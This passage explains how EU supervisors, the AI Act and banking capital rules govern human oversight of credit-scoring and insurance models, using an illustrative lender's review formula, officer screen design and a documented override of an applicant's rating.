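EIOPA's guidance on human oversight mostly concerns how insurers organise it. The board answers for the overall use of AI and needs to know enough about it. Compliance and audit staff check that the use is lawful, the data protection officer checks how the systems handle personal data, and the actuarial function controls the systems within its field. Insurers should document these roles and the procedures for escalating problems, train the staff involved, and have them help to find and reduce bias. The Opinion has no equivalent of BaFin's thresholds, so a claims manager cannot use it to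 decide which claims to read. From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors apply the Opinion.

EIOPA suggests that insurers can compensate with other safeguards, including more human oversight, in individual cases where a system is too complex to explain fully and no suitable alternative exists. It mentions systems that process images, video or text.

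An insurer should rely on people to make up for an opaque model only where they can judge the case independently of it. If software estimates a repair at €1,800 from a photograph of a dented door, a claims handler can make her own estimate from the same photograph without knowing how the software reached its figure. But if a model combines 200 variables into a fraud score of 0.83, she has nothing comparable to look at. Without an explanation of the score, she can only investigate the claim from scratch or accept the number.

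### The French and Dutch papers

The ACPR, France's supervisor of banks and insurers, considered how much to automate by looking at how AI decisions are explained. It held workshops with a few volunteer firms on money laundering, credit scoring and insurance sales. Dupont, Fliche and Yang (2020), who worked at the ACPR, set out what they learned in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance*. They ask firms to determine early whether the AI fills a critical function, either because operations depend on it or because a failure could break the law.

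They then distinguish four levels of explanation. The first states what the algorithm is for and how its results vary with the data. The second justifies why it produced a result, and the third describes approximately how it works inside. The fourth is an analysis detailed enough to prove that the algorithm works correctly, which requires a line-by-line review of the code. The right level depends on who needs the explanation and on the risk.

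The same system can need several levels of explanation at once. For software that raises asset-freezing alerts, Dupont and colleagues suggest the lowest level for the analyst who examines each alert, a justification for staff who monitor the process, and the approximate account for an auditor. The analyst makes the decision but needs the least explanation because she investigates an alert in the same way whether a fixed rule or a learned model raised it. She would need to know more if the software changed her method. The claims handler's inspection of the dented door is likewise useful because the software does not change how she does it.

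Dupont and colleagues also point out that human intervention creates risks of its own. Employees may bring their own biases into the explanation of a result, and may feel more responsible when they contradict the algorithm than when they confirm it. If a loan officer approves a loan against the software's recommendation and the borrower defaults, everyone can see that the decision was his, but nobody is likely to find out if he goes along with a wrong refusal. A firm that wants real scrutiny therefore has to make it safe for staff to disagree with the algorithm.

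The ACPR's consultation on the paper drew 26 written responses from banks, technology suppliers, consultancies, trade associations and researchers, according to Dupont (2020), in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d’intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*. He calls this a relatively small number, though the responses averaged 18 pages.

A year earlier, the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), had published its own discussion paper, *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector* (van der Burgt, 2019). The paper proposed 17 principles and a grid for deciding how fully they apply. One side of the grid is materiality, meaning how much the system matters to customers or to business continuity. The other is the system's purpose, which rises from describing past events, through diagnosing, predicting and recommending, to acting automatically.

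On this grid, the same credit model counts as prediction if an officer reads its estimate and makes his own decision, and as automation if the estimate triggers a refusal. The grid thus treats automation as a reason for stricter controls, whereas BaFin starts from the risk and determines how much human involvement it requires. A lender that applied the Dutch approach carelessly could move its model to a less demanding position by placing an officer between the estimate and the refusal, but applicants would be no safer if the officer only confirmed the estimate. BaFin's condition that human involvement must bring a real benefit rules this out.

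For material systems, van der Burgt wants a human in the loop, on the loop or both. He suggests limits that either cap a model's results or pass the decision to an expert. Anna's lender uses both kinds if it refers every case with a probability between 5% and 9% and forbids the software to lend anyone more than €15,000. Firms should regularly compare a material AI system with a conventional model, much as the lender does by keeping its old regression running. Where appropriate, an expert should review a decision when a customer asks, taking into account any verified information the customer adds. This 2019 suggestion is close to the right borrowers get under the new Consumer Credit Directive.

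| | What calls for more control | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| BaFin, 2021 | How critical the process is to the firm, its risks, and how far a result departs from the standard | Approve unusual results, check the data, and stop the process to examine the model |
| EIOPA, 2025 | Effects on customers, including vulnerability and access to insurance, and effects on the insurer | Fill defined roles throughout the system's life, with more oversight where results are hard to explain |
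| Dupont and colleagues, 2020 | Whether the AI fills a critical function; for explanations, who receives them and the risk | Confirm or reject results, with an explanation suited to the task |
| van der Burgt, 2019 | Importance to customers and business continuity, and how close the system comes to acting alone | Review material systems, decide cases outside set limits, and re-examine decisions on request |

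The choice of criteria can change how much oversight a model is judged to need. Suppose a large bank uses a model to refuse basic accounts to a few hundred people a year. The bank would hardly notice if the model failed, so oversight would be light if it depended on how critical the process is to the firm. But a person without an account can struggle to receive wages or rent a flat. EIOPA's criteria, although written for insurers, would cover this harm under vulnerability and financial inclusion, and the Dutch grid would cover it under materiality for customers. A bank could also count it among the "risks" BaFin refers to, but that wording leaves the decision to the bank.

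### Which applications to refer

A lender still has to turn these principles into a number of files on somebody's desk. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

Anna's lender receives 10,000 applications a month. Its software approves 7,000, refuses 1,500 and refers 1,500 to credit officers. At 20 minutes each, the referrals take 500 hours, while reviewing every application would take 3,333. Each officer has about 140 hours a month for reading files, so the lender needs four officers to handle referrals and would need 24 to review everything. It therefore needs a contingency plan for when its stopping rule halts the software, because it cannot find 20 more officers that day.

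To decide whether a particular application is worth referring, the lender can compare what a review is likely to gain with what it costs. It should refer the application if

[qc − (1 − q)s]L > k

Here q is the chance that the model's decision is wrong, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision, and s is the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. L is the cost of a wrong decision, and k is the cost of a review. A review therefore has a chance qc of repairing an error and a chance (1 − q)s of creating one. The expected gain is L[qc − (1 − q)s].

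A decision is "wrong" here if the lender would have decided differently with complete and correct facts, so q is not the probability of default. An applicant with a true default probability of 10% would probably repay, but the lender is still right to refuse her because its break-even point is about 9%.

In this example, the reviewer catches half of the wrong decisions (c = 0.5) and changes one correct decision in 20 to a wrong one (s = 0.05). A wrong decision costs €2,000 and a review costs €15.

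For a doubtful application with q = 0.2, the review has a 10% chance of repairing an error and a 4% chance of creating one. The difference of 6 percentage points is worth €120, or €105 after the cost of the review.

For a clear application with q = 0.02, the review has a 1% chance of correcting an error and a 4.9% chance of introducing one, because the model is usually right and the officer sees far more correct decisions than wrong ones. The review costs the lender €78 on average, excluding the officer's pay.

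The break-even point is q = (s + k/L)/(c + s), or about 10.5%. If reviews cost nothing, it would fall only to about 9.1%. The best argument against reviewing every decision is that when q is below this lower threshold, the lender would do better to leave the decision alone even if the review were free.

The result depends heavily on the reviewer. A reviewer who catches only one error in five spoils as many decisions as he repairs, so reviewing the doubtful application gains nothing. If the reviewer never spoils a right answer, a review is worth its €15 cost once q reaches 1.5%. An officer who approves whatever the software proposes has c = 0 and s = 0, so each of his reviews costs €15 and corrects nothing, which illustrates BaFin's objection to mere approval. A lender has to measure c and s for its own reviewers rather than assume them.

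Under this formula, higher stakes alone justify only slightly more human involvement. If a wrong decision costs €20,000 instead of €2,000, the break-even point falls only from 10.5% to 9.2%, because the reviewer's own mistakes also become ten times as expensive. Sending more files to the same hurried officer is therefore a poor response. Suppose the lender instead gives him an hour per file, at a cost of €45, and he then catches 70% of errors and wrongly changes only 2% of correct decisions. The break-even point falls to about 3.1%. High stakes are mainly a reason to improve reviews, which then makes it worthwhile to refer more cases.

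### What the formula leaves out

The formula assigns every mistake the same cost, but wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly approving one cost a lender different amounts. In Anna's first application, the lender earns €600 if she repays and loses €6,000 if she defaults. With those figures, wrongly refusing an applicant with a 3% default probability costs the lender about €400 in expected profit, while approving one whose true probability is 40% costs it about €2,000.

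With these two costs and the same reviewer, the lender gains from reviewing an approval when the chance of error exceeds about 3.4%, and from reviewing a refusal when it exceeds about 38%. A lender that considered only its own accounts would therefore have officers review many of its approvals and hardly any of its refusals. But the refused applicants are the ones who complain, and with good reason. The lender's calculation leaves out what Anna loses when she cannot borrow or has to borrow at a higher rate. A supervisor who cares about customers would want the lender to add that loss to L.

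Customers' rights apply whatever the formula's result. If 10% of the 1,500 refused applicants ask for a review, the lender needs 50 more hours of review time a month. Many of these reviews will be worth the time even by the lender's own calculation, because a complaint is evidence that the refusal may be wrong. A refusal with a 2% chance of being wrong may have a 50% chance once the applicant has sent a letter showing that the credit agency's entry is false. With the original single cost of €2,000, the expected gain from reviewing it is then €450. The legal limits on full automation also still apply, so a lender cannot use a low q to justify a process that Article 22 prohibits.

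Finally, the formula treats each application separately, although errors often have a common cause. Suppose a software update makes the system read some annual incomes as monthly ones, causing wrong approvals in 2% of the 8,500 automatic decisions, or 170 a month. The affected applicants look rich, so the model gives them very low default probabilities and refers none of them. At €2,000 per wrong approval, the fault costs €340,000 a month. The lender's estimate of q will not reveal the fault, because the estimate comes from the same bad data.

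Officers can find such a fault by reading a random sample of the automatic decisions. If they read 300 and recognise the fault half the times it appears, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 95%. The work takes 100 hours and costs €4,500. The officers should report what they find but leave the decisions unchanged until someone has confirmed the error, so that they don't overturn correct decisions. The sample should include refusals as well as approvals.

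Once the same error has turned up in several files, the lender should halt the automatic approvals, correct the income field and review the loans it has already granted. Reading more files one by one is a slow way to limit the damage.

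## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight in credit scoring and insurance

The supervisors' principles largely let firms decide how much oversight a system needs, but the AI Act sets binding rules for two groups of systems that it classes as high-risk. Point 5(b) of its Annex III lists AI systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons (individuals rather than companies) or establish their credit score. Point 5(c) lists those intended for risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance.

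Firms must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and must then appoint people to do so. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act covers only software that "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. It is unclear whether logistic regression meets this definition, but a model built from decision trees and trained on past loans almost certainly does. Anna's lender uses this kind of model in the examples below.

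### Which systems the Act covers

The Act does not define creditworthiness or credit scores. The most detailed interpretation so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines were due on 2 February, but officials wanted more time to provide legal certainty, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The consultation closed on 23 June, and the Commission does not seem to have published a final version by late October. The guidelines would not bind the courts even once final.

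The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission looks at the whole presentation of the product, so a vendor that advertises a tool as suitable for everything cannot avoid the rules by excluding credit scoring in one line of its terms of service.

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? | Reason |
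|---|---|---|
| Scoring for consumer loans and mortgages | Yes | It evaluates a person's creditworthiness |
| A credit agency's scoring for lenders | Yes | The lender using the score need not run the system |
| Scoring of companies from their accounts | No | A company is not a natural person |
| Detection of forged payslips | No | Point 5(b) excludes the detection of financial fraud |
| Valuation of a house offered as collateral | No | It assesses the house, not the borrower |
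| Monitoring of loans already granted | No | It tracks the bank's own exposure |
| Risk assessment or pricing in life and health insurance | Yes | Point 5(c) covers both |
| Pricing of car and home insurance | No | Point 5(c) covers only life and health |
| Checking of health insurance claims | No | It neither assesses nor prices the customer's risk |

Some of these distinctions are less clear than they appear in the table. The draft limits point 5(b) to credit that counts as an essential service, which excludes premium credit cards and holiday loans. A court might disagree, because this limit comes from the heading of point 5 and isn't mentioned in point 5(b) itself. The exclusion would help few lenders anyway, because a model that scores both holiday loans and ordinary loans is still high-risk.

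Sole traders are natural persons, but under the draft a system that scores a sole trader's business using only business data is not high-risk. The draft also excludes the assessment of an owner who guarantees a loan to her company, because the company is the main beneficiary. The second exclusion seems questionable, because the owner may have to repay the loan from her savings if the company fails.

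Software that only sets the interest rate on a loan falls outside point 5(b), even if it uses a credit score as an input. A lender could score an applicant with a high-risk system, then use a separate system that is not high-risk to quote 19% interest, which the applicant might experience as a refusal. If one system both scores applicants and sets rates, the whole system is high-risk. In life and health insurance, by contrast, a system that only sets prices is high-risk.

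The fraud exception applies if detecting fraud is the system's main purpose, even if the lender also uses its output to assess creditworthiness. So if fraud software wrongly flags an applicant's payslip as forged and the lender refuses the loan as a result, the Act's oversight rules do not apply to that software, though Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply. Anti-money-laundering software also falls outside point 5(b), unless the bank links it to credit scoring and intends it for both purposes. Point 5(c) has no fraud exception, so an insurer's fraud check falls outside it only if the check is a separate system.

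In the draft, "life and health insurance" is a fairly broad category that includes long-term care insurance, accident insurance, personal pensions, and life insurance that repays a mortgage if the borrower dies.

Many large banks use internal models to calculate how much capital they need. A model used only for that purpose is not high-risk, but one that also scores applicants is. If a bank has two systems and one provides input to the other, only the scoring system is high-risk. Supervisors and banks will have to work out case by case whether a bank really has two systems or just one.

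### Why adding a person does not help

Under the GDPR, a lender can keep a decision outside Article 22 by giving a person real influence over it, but human involvement does not change how the AI Act classifies a system. The European Commission argues that this is because it does not change what the system is for. A lender's credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk whether it refuses an applicant by itself or only gives a credit officer a score to consider.

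Article 6(3) does let a provider exempt a listed system that has little influence on the decision. The system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
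- prepare for an assessment.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Its examples from visas and school admissions suggest that a lender could exempt software that turns scanned payslips into text, sorts documents into fixed folders or flags incomplete forms. Software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" would not qualify, because those labels are already a judgement about the case. Software that recommends a decision would not qualify either, even if the officer is free to ignore the recommendation.

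The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their economic situation, health or reliability. Credit scoring and individual risk assessment in life insurance both do this, so the exemption is only useful for the software around the model.

A system also loses the exemption if it profiles staff. The draft gives the example of software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. A bank's software would presumably lose the exemption too if it evaluated credit officers in the same way.

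Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can order corrections, and can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### Linked systems and agents

The European Commission would treat several programs as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision on an applicant. Under this approach, a lender could not avoid the high-risk rules just by splitting such a system into one program that extracts income from bank statements, another that labels it "stable" or "unstable", and a third that compares the results with a cut-off. The same applies to AI agents, such as one that requests an applicant's documents, calls the scoring model and drafts the refusal.

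Separable parts can keep their exemption if their outputs don't materially influence the assessment. This condition is hard to apply to software that reads payslips. The draft guidelines treat turning scans into text as a narrow procedural task, but the resulting income figure clearly influences the decision. The final guidelines ought to settle this, since nearly every automated lender uses such software.

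### Article 14 on a loan officer's screen

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only when the system is used for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Under Article 14, Anna's lender can continue to refuse clear cases automatically, as long as its staff can notice when something goes wrong, reverse decisions and stop the system. The GDPR determines separately whether the lender may automate those refusals.

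The overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the model gives Anna a 6% probability of default and refers her to a credit officer. The screen described here is invented, and the Act does not prescribe a layout.

The officer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. A manual on the intranet is little help with an individual file, but his screen could show that the model learned from 80,000 loans, of which only 300 went to people who, like Anna, had been self-employed for less than a year. He would then know to look at her contracts and give less weight to the 6%. The screen could also show that the model has referred 30% of applications since this morning, compared with the usual 15%. A fault in the data is a more likely cause than a sudden change in who wants a loan.

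He must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak requirement, because he can know about the bias and still follow the model. A warning at the top of the screen might satisfy the wording, but he would probably stop noticing it within days. It would be better to hide the 6% until he has recorded a provisional decision, as in the sanctions screening example. The screen should also not preselect "refuse".

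The Act also requires that the officer be able to interpret the output correctly. The 6% is Anna's probability of default, and he should not read it as the chance that approving her would be a mistake. He can also easily misread it next to a credit agency's score, because a high score may be good while a high probability of default is bad. The screen should therefore show the scale, the cut-offs and the main reasons for the result, for example that a missed payment raised Anna's probability from 3% to 6%. With a tree-based model, the lender generally needs extra software to estimate how much each fact contributed, and the officer should know that these contributions are estimates.

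A life insurance underwriter has the same problem if the screen shows only that a customer's medication raised her premium. He cannot tell whether the model treated her beta blockers as a sign of heart disease, though doctors also prescribe them for migraine.

Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A credit officer therefore has to be able to approve an application when the model recommends refusal. The officer also needs to be able to correct a false entry and rerun the model, and to reopen an automatic refusal. If the software locks a file after an automatic refusal, even an officer who understands the output well cannot reverse it.

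Finally, someone must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. In lending, a safe state would be one in which applications wait in a queue and no money leaves the bank. Refusing every application while the model is off would protect the bank but not the applicants. The lender does not have to let every credit officer halt all lending. An officer's button could pause the application under review and alert a risk officer, who has the authority to suspend the model and switch to the old regression.

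### What the vendor must do and what the lender must do

When a lender buys its scoring software, the vendor, as the provider, must make human oversight possible, and the lender, as the deployer, must carry it out.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an explainer on a legal blog, lists the vendor's main tasks. The vendor must manage the product's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the product conforms to the Act, attach the CE mark and register the system in the EU database. For credit scoring and insurance, the vendor can assess conformity itself, without an outside body. It must also identify the oversight measures and either build them into the product or describe what the lender should do.

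The vendor should do this work during development, because it is harder to do afterwards. For example, if a vendor did not design its model to give reasons for individual results, the officer's screen may not be able to show any.

Under Article 26, a lender must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A lender can provide some of these without the others. A trained officer may lack the authority to approve a loan that the model would refuse, or may have that authority but lack support because there are only 72 seconds to review each file.

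The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) relaxed a related duty. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", a general understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change Article 26's stricter standard for overseers. A short online course might therefore be enough for branch employees who use a chatbot, but probably not for the credit officers who oversee the scoring model.

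The lender must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authorities. Banks and insurers meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial law. The lender must keep the system's automatic logs, generally for at least six months.

A deployer must also inform people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. This applies to approvals as well as refusals, whereas the notice under the Consumer Credit Directive goes to rejected applicants.

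### How a lender becomes a provider

A bank that builds its own scoring model has the duties of both provider and deployer. A bank can also take on the provider's duties by accident, for instance if its credit department instructs a general-purpose chatbot to read bank statements and grade applicants from A to E. Data Protection Report points out that a firm using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it developed nothing.

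If a bank turns a chatbot into a high-risk system, the original vendor normally has to help by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving the bank technical access for testing. Under the European Union's amended text, the vendor does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Banks therefore have reason to read the terms of use first, because a bank that ignores such a clause would have to document and test a model that it cannot inspect.

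### Assessing the impact in advance

Article 27 requires firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Most other private deployers of high-risk systems are exempt.

The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the firm will use the system, and how long and how often it will use it;
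- the groups of people likely to be affected, and the harms they may suffer;
- the human oversight;
- what the firm will do if the harms occur, including how it handles complaints.

For Anna's lender, this might mean writing that the model will assess 10,000 applications a month, and that recent immigrants could suffer because their credit files are short. It might add that four officers will read the 1,500 referrals and a random sample of the automatic decisions, and that refused applicants can ask for a review. The lender should then notice that the model may refuse a recent immigrant automatically, without an officer ever seeing the application. It could respond by referring all refusals based on short files to an officer.

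The firm must send the results to the authority that supervises it under the Act, and update the assessment when circumstances change. The 2026 amendments allow the firm to reuse or refer to parts of its GDPR data protection impact assessment. They also require the Commission's AI Office to develop a questionnaire for the assessments required by the Act, possibly as an automated tool. This will save work, but a form completed with the help of software may be weaker evidence that anyone has thought about the applicants.

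### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

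The right to an explanation under Article 86 also applies when a person made the final decision, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. But it applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, and it does not include a human review. Anna gets both an explanation and a review under the Consumer Credit Directive, so Article 86 adds little for her.

Article 86 of the AI Act should matter more to people applying for life insurance than to people applying for credit, because the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover insurance. Suppose an underwriter doubles a customer's premium after reading a model's risk assessment. Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if the underwriter had real influence on the decision. Under Article 86, the customer could ask what the model contributed and why the premium doubled.

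Article 86 fits credit agencies less well. Under the Commission's draft, the agency that runs the scoring system is its deployer, even when a bank uses the score to decide. But Article 86 covers decisions made by the deployer, and here the bank makes the decision. An applicant might then be unable to get an explanation from either firm, the same gap the CJEU found in SCHUFA. The court could close it in the same way, by treating the score itself as a decision. Until then, the applicant is better off relying on the GDPR.

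### The missing standard

Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do but not how to test whether they can. A technical standard is supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a new one of August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

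The published standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it will not specify what a vendor should put on a loan officer's screen. The three draft standards open for public comment in May covered risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, but not human oversight, according to Data Protection Report.

Vendors can comply without a standard, but they have to justify their own solution. For oversight, the best evidence would probably be a test with real users. A vendor could plant errors in 200 files and measure how many credit officers catch using the interface it intends to sell. Such a test would support its case better than a "stop" button alone, whatever the eventual standard requires.

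### The new date

The European Union postponed the rules partly because the standards were delayed and partly because member states were slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce them. The amending regulation dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have started. They now start on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts.

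The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and Articles 14, 26 and 27. Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation, is in Chapter IX and so has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But customers probably can't use it yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A customer who wants an explanation before then should rely on the GDPR or, where it applies, the Consumer Credit Directive.

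### What happens to existing credit models

The Act will not apply to a model that is already in use on 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. The amended Article 111 sets this cut-off, replacing the earlier date of 2 August 2026, which still appears in one place in the draft guidelines. The change gives lenders 16 more months to put models into service under the old rules.

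Neither the vendor nor the lender has duties under the high-risk rules for that model while the exemption lasts. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but has no end date for private lenders and insurers.

The exemption also covers later copies of a system. According to the preamble to the amending regulation, a firm that has lawfully put one unit on the market can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor could sell a scoring product to one bank in November 2027 and to 50 more in 2029, and none of the copies would need to comply. This gives vendors a strong reason to release products before the deadline. A bank buying scoring software in 2029 would need to know when the first copy went on the market to tell whether the exemption applies.

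How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. Suppose Anna's lender puts its tree-based model into service in June 2027. Lowering its cut-off from 9% to 8% in 2028 would change how it uses the model but hardly alter the model's design. Replacing the trees with a neural network, or adding data from applicants' bank accounts, would probably change the design significantly.

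Refitting the same type of model to newer loans is the difficult case, and the most common. None of the banks in the ECB workshops let their models learn continuously, so they have to refit them from time to time. A lender can argue that the design hasn't changed because the variables and method are the same. But refitting can produce entirely different decision trees, and some applicants whom the old model approved will now be refused.

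The AI Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is of little use for old models, because they never had a conformity assessment. For models that banks also use to calculate their capital, the European Commission refers to the definition of a material change in banking rules. Under those rules, materiality depends largely on the effect on the bank's capital, so a change could greatly affect applicants in one district without counting as material.

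Banks whose scoring models need supervisory approval should allow time for it. In the Commission's view, a bank that installs a changed model in a test environment has not put it into service until the supervisor approves the change. A bank still waiting for approval of a significantly redesigned scoring model on 2 December 2027 would therefore probably have to bring the model into line with the Act.

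The exemption gives lenders an incentive to leave old models unchanged, even when a newer one would be more accurate or easier for officers to understand. This incentive should weaken gradually, because a model fitted to 2025 loans will predict less well as the economy changes, and a lender that doesn't update it will lose money.

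## How banks control and record decisions that override a model

A bank that leaves an old credit model unchanged may never have to apply the AI Act's oversight rules to it, but banking law may still require the bank to control who can overrule the model. The main provisions are Articles 172(3) and 174 of the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), Regulation (EU) No 575/2013, which has applied since January 2014, long before the AI Act.

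The CRR is meant to stop banks from failing. It requires a bank to fund part of its lending with capital, which is money from its owners that can absorb losses, and riskier loans need more capital. If a loan officer makes a borrower look safer than they are, the bank holds too little capital. The rules therefore treat human judgement both as a check on the model and as a risk the bank must control.

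### Which banks and models the rules bind

A bank can calculate its capital for credit risk using either the standardised approach, which applies percentages set by the regulation, or the Internal Ratings Based (IRB) approach, which uses the bank's own models. It needs its supervisor's permission to use the IRB approach, and again before it makes a material change, as the EBA's *Final report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) explains. Articles 172(3) and 174 apply only to the models banks use under the IRB approach.

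These rules affect applicants because a bank that uses IRB ratings to calculate its capital requirements must also give those ratings an essential role in approving and rejecting loans. Suppose Anna's lender is a bank with permission to use its consumer loan model to calculate capital requirements.

A small bank on the standardised approach has more freedom, but the EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, which have applied since June 2021, cover it too. Under paragraphs 53 to 55, management must understand the automated models the bank uses for lending, including their limits. The bank must be able to trace how an input led to a result, and it needs procedures for overriding the model and escalating difficult cases. Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, a wiki entry based on the guidelines, adds that the bank should document how it uses the model's results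 and monitor how automated decisions affect the quality of its loans.

The guidelines also have a wider purpose than the CRR. According to the EBA's *Explanatory note on guidelines on loan origination and monitoring*, they aim for fair treatment of consumers as well as sound loans. But they cover overrides in much less detail than the IRB rules do.

### What the IRB rules require

An IRB model sorts borrowers into grades, or sometimes into pools for consumer loans, and the bank estimates a probability of default for each grade or pool. Article 174 requires the bank to complement a statistical model with human judgement and oversight. Staff must review the model's ratings, look for errors caused by its weaknesses, and consider relevant information that it leaves out. The bank must also document how it combines staff judgement with the model's results.

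A person does not have to read every application. Banks usually rate consumer loans fully automatically, and the ECB expects a bank with more data to rely more on its model.

Article 172(3) requires the bank to document when staff may override the model's inputs or outputs and who may approve this. The bank must also record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the affected loans perform.

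The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/439* (2022) specifies what supervisors must verify, so a bank must meet it to keep its permission. Under Article 24, the bank needs a written policy that sets out the permitted grounds for an override, its maximum size, and the stage at which staff may make it. The bank must analyse the results for each member of staff who overrides the model. Article 39 requires it to assess what human judgement adds to the rating system, if possible by calculating how much the ratings improve.

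In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) uses "override" only for a discretionary judgement about the borrower's creditworthiness that changes an input or a result of the rating process.

| What happens | Is it an override? |
|---|---|
| An officer rates a company's management as "good" in a field the model requires | No, the judgement is a normal input |
| The software downgrades a borrower who is more than 30 days late | No, the rule is part of the rating system |
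| An officer replaces the income figure with his own estimate | Yes, of an input |
| An officer moves a borrower from grade 7 to grade 6 | Yes, of an output |
| An officer accepts grade 7 but lends against the bank's policy | No, it is an exception to the policy |
| An officer deletes a debt that the borrower never owed | Probably not, because he is correcting a fact |

The bank should also record exceptions. Otherwise, an officer who expects trouble getting an override approved could leave the rating unchanged and make the loan anyway.

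### One override, from request to outcome

Suppose Anna left her job eight months ago to become a self-employed physiotherapist. The model puts her in grade 7, with an 11% probability of default, and the software rejects her application. She asks for a review and submits a two-year contract with a clinic. The credit officer has no data errors to correct, but the model has no field for contracts and treats most newly self-employed people alike.

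The officer opens an override request and picks the reason code "contracted income not captured by the model" from the bank's list. He adds a short explanation, attaches the contract and proposes grade 5, which has a 4% probability of default. The request is within the bank's policy, which allows a move of at most two grades in the borrower's favour.

A loan officer who wants to override a model's rating cannot approve the override himself. The European Commission assumes that people who make loans tend to give better ratings to sell more loans. The person who approves the override therefore must not be involved in making or renewing loans, and her pay must not depend on that work. The senior managers of the lending department and the approver's department must also report to different members of the bank's management body.

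An analyst in the risk department reads the contract and notices that the clinic can cancel it with three months' notice. She agrees only to grade 6, at 7%. This falls between the lender's two cut-offs, so the officer may decide, and he approves the loan.

The bank records the original, proposed and final grades, along with the reason, the evidence and the names of the two employees involved. It should also record which version of the model produced the rating. The AI Act's general minimum of six months for keeping logs would be too short, because a borrower could default in the eleventh month.

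After a year, the bank adds the outcome to the record. If Anna has repaid on time, that is only weak evidence that the officer was right, because the model had estimated an 89% chance that she would not default. The bank needs many such cases to judge its officers.

### Overriding a machine-learning model

In July 2025 the ECB issued a revised guide with a section on machine learning, and the June 2026 edition keeps that section. Like other supervisory guidance, the guide adds no new legal duties. It uses "machine learning" to mean complex models that are hard to explain, and expressly excludes logistic regression, whose status under the AI Act is unclear.

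A bank that replaces a regression model with decision trees normally needs permission, because the ECB generally treats the switch as a material change. The bank must also show that the gain in accuracy or efficiency justifies the extra complexity.

When the link between a model's inputs and results is not straightforward, the ECB expects the bank to use tools that estimate how much each important factor contributed to a rating. The tools' explanations must be robust, accurate and "actionable", meaning that the officer can use them to decide whether to override the rating. Staff should consult these tools before an override, and the ECB advises banks to record which ones staff used. The tools can themselves be models, so the bank must document their weaknesses too.

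An officer needs this information partly to avoid counting the same fact twice. Suppose the model has no field for contracts but uses the payments into Anna's bank account. The clinic's monthly payments have then already improved her rating, so if the officer upgrades her because of the contract, he counts some of the same income again. He could check for this by reading a list if the model had five variables, but with 200 he depends on the explanation tool. The ECB therefore wants the record to describe the information the model did not capture and why it matters.

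Changing an input can be harder than changing the model's result, because inputs may depend on each other. If an officer raises an applicant's income but leaves her debt-to-income ratio unchanged, the model calculates a rating from inconsistent figures. The ECB asks banks to apply input overrides consistently and to consider how the adjusted variables are related.

### Who checks the officers and the model

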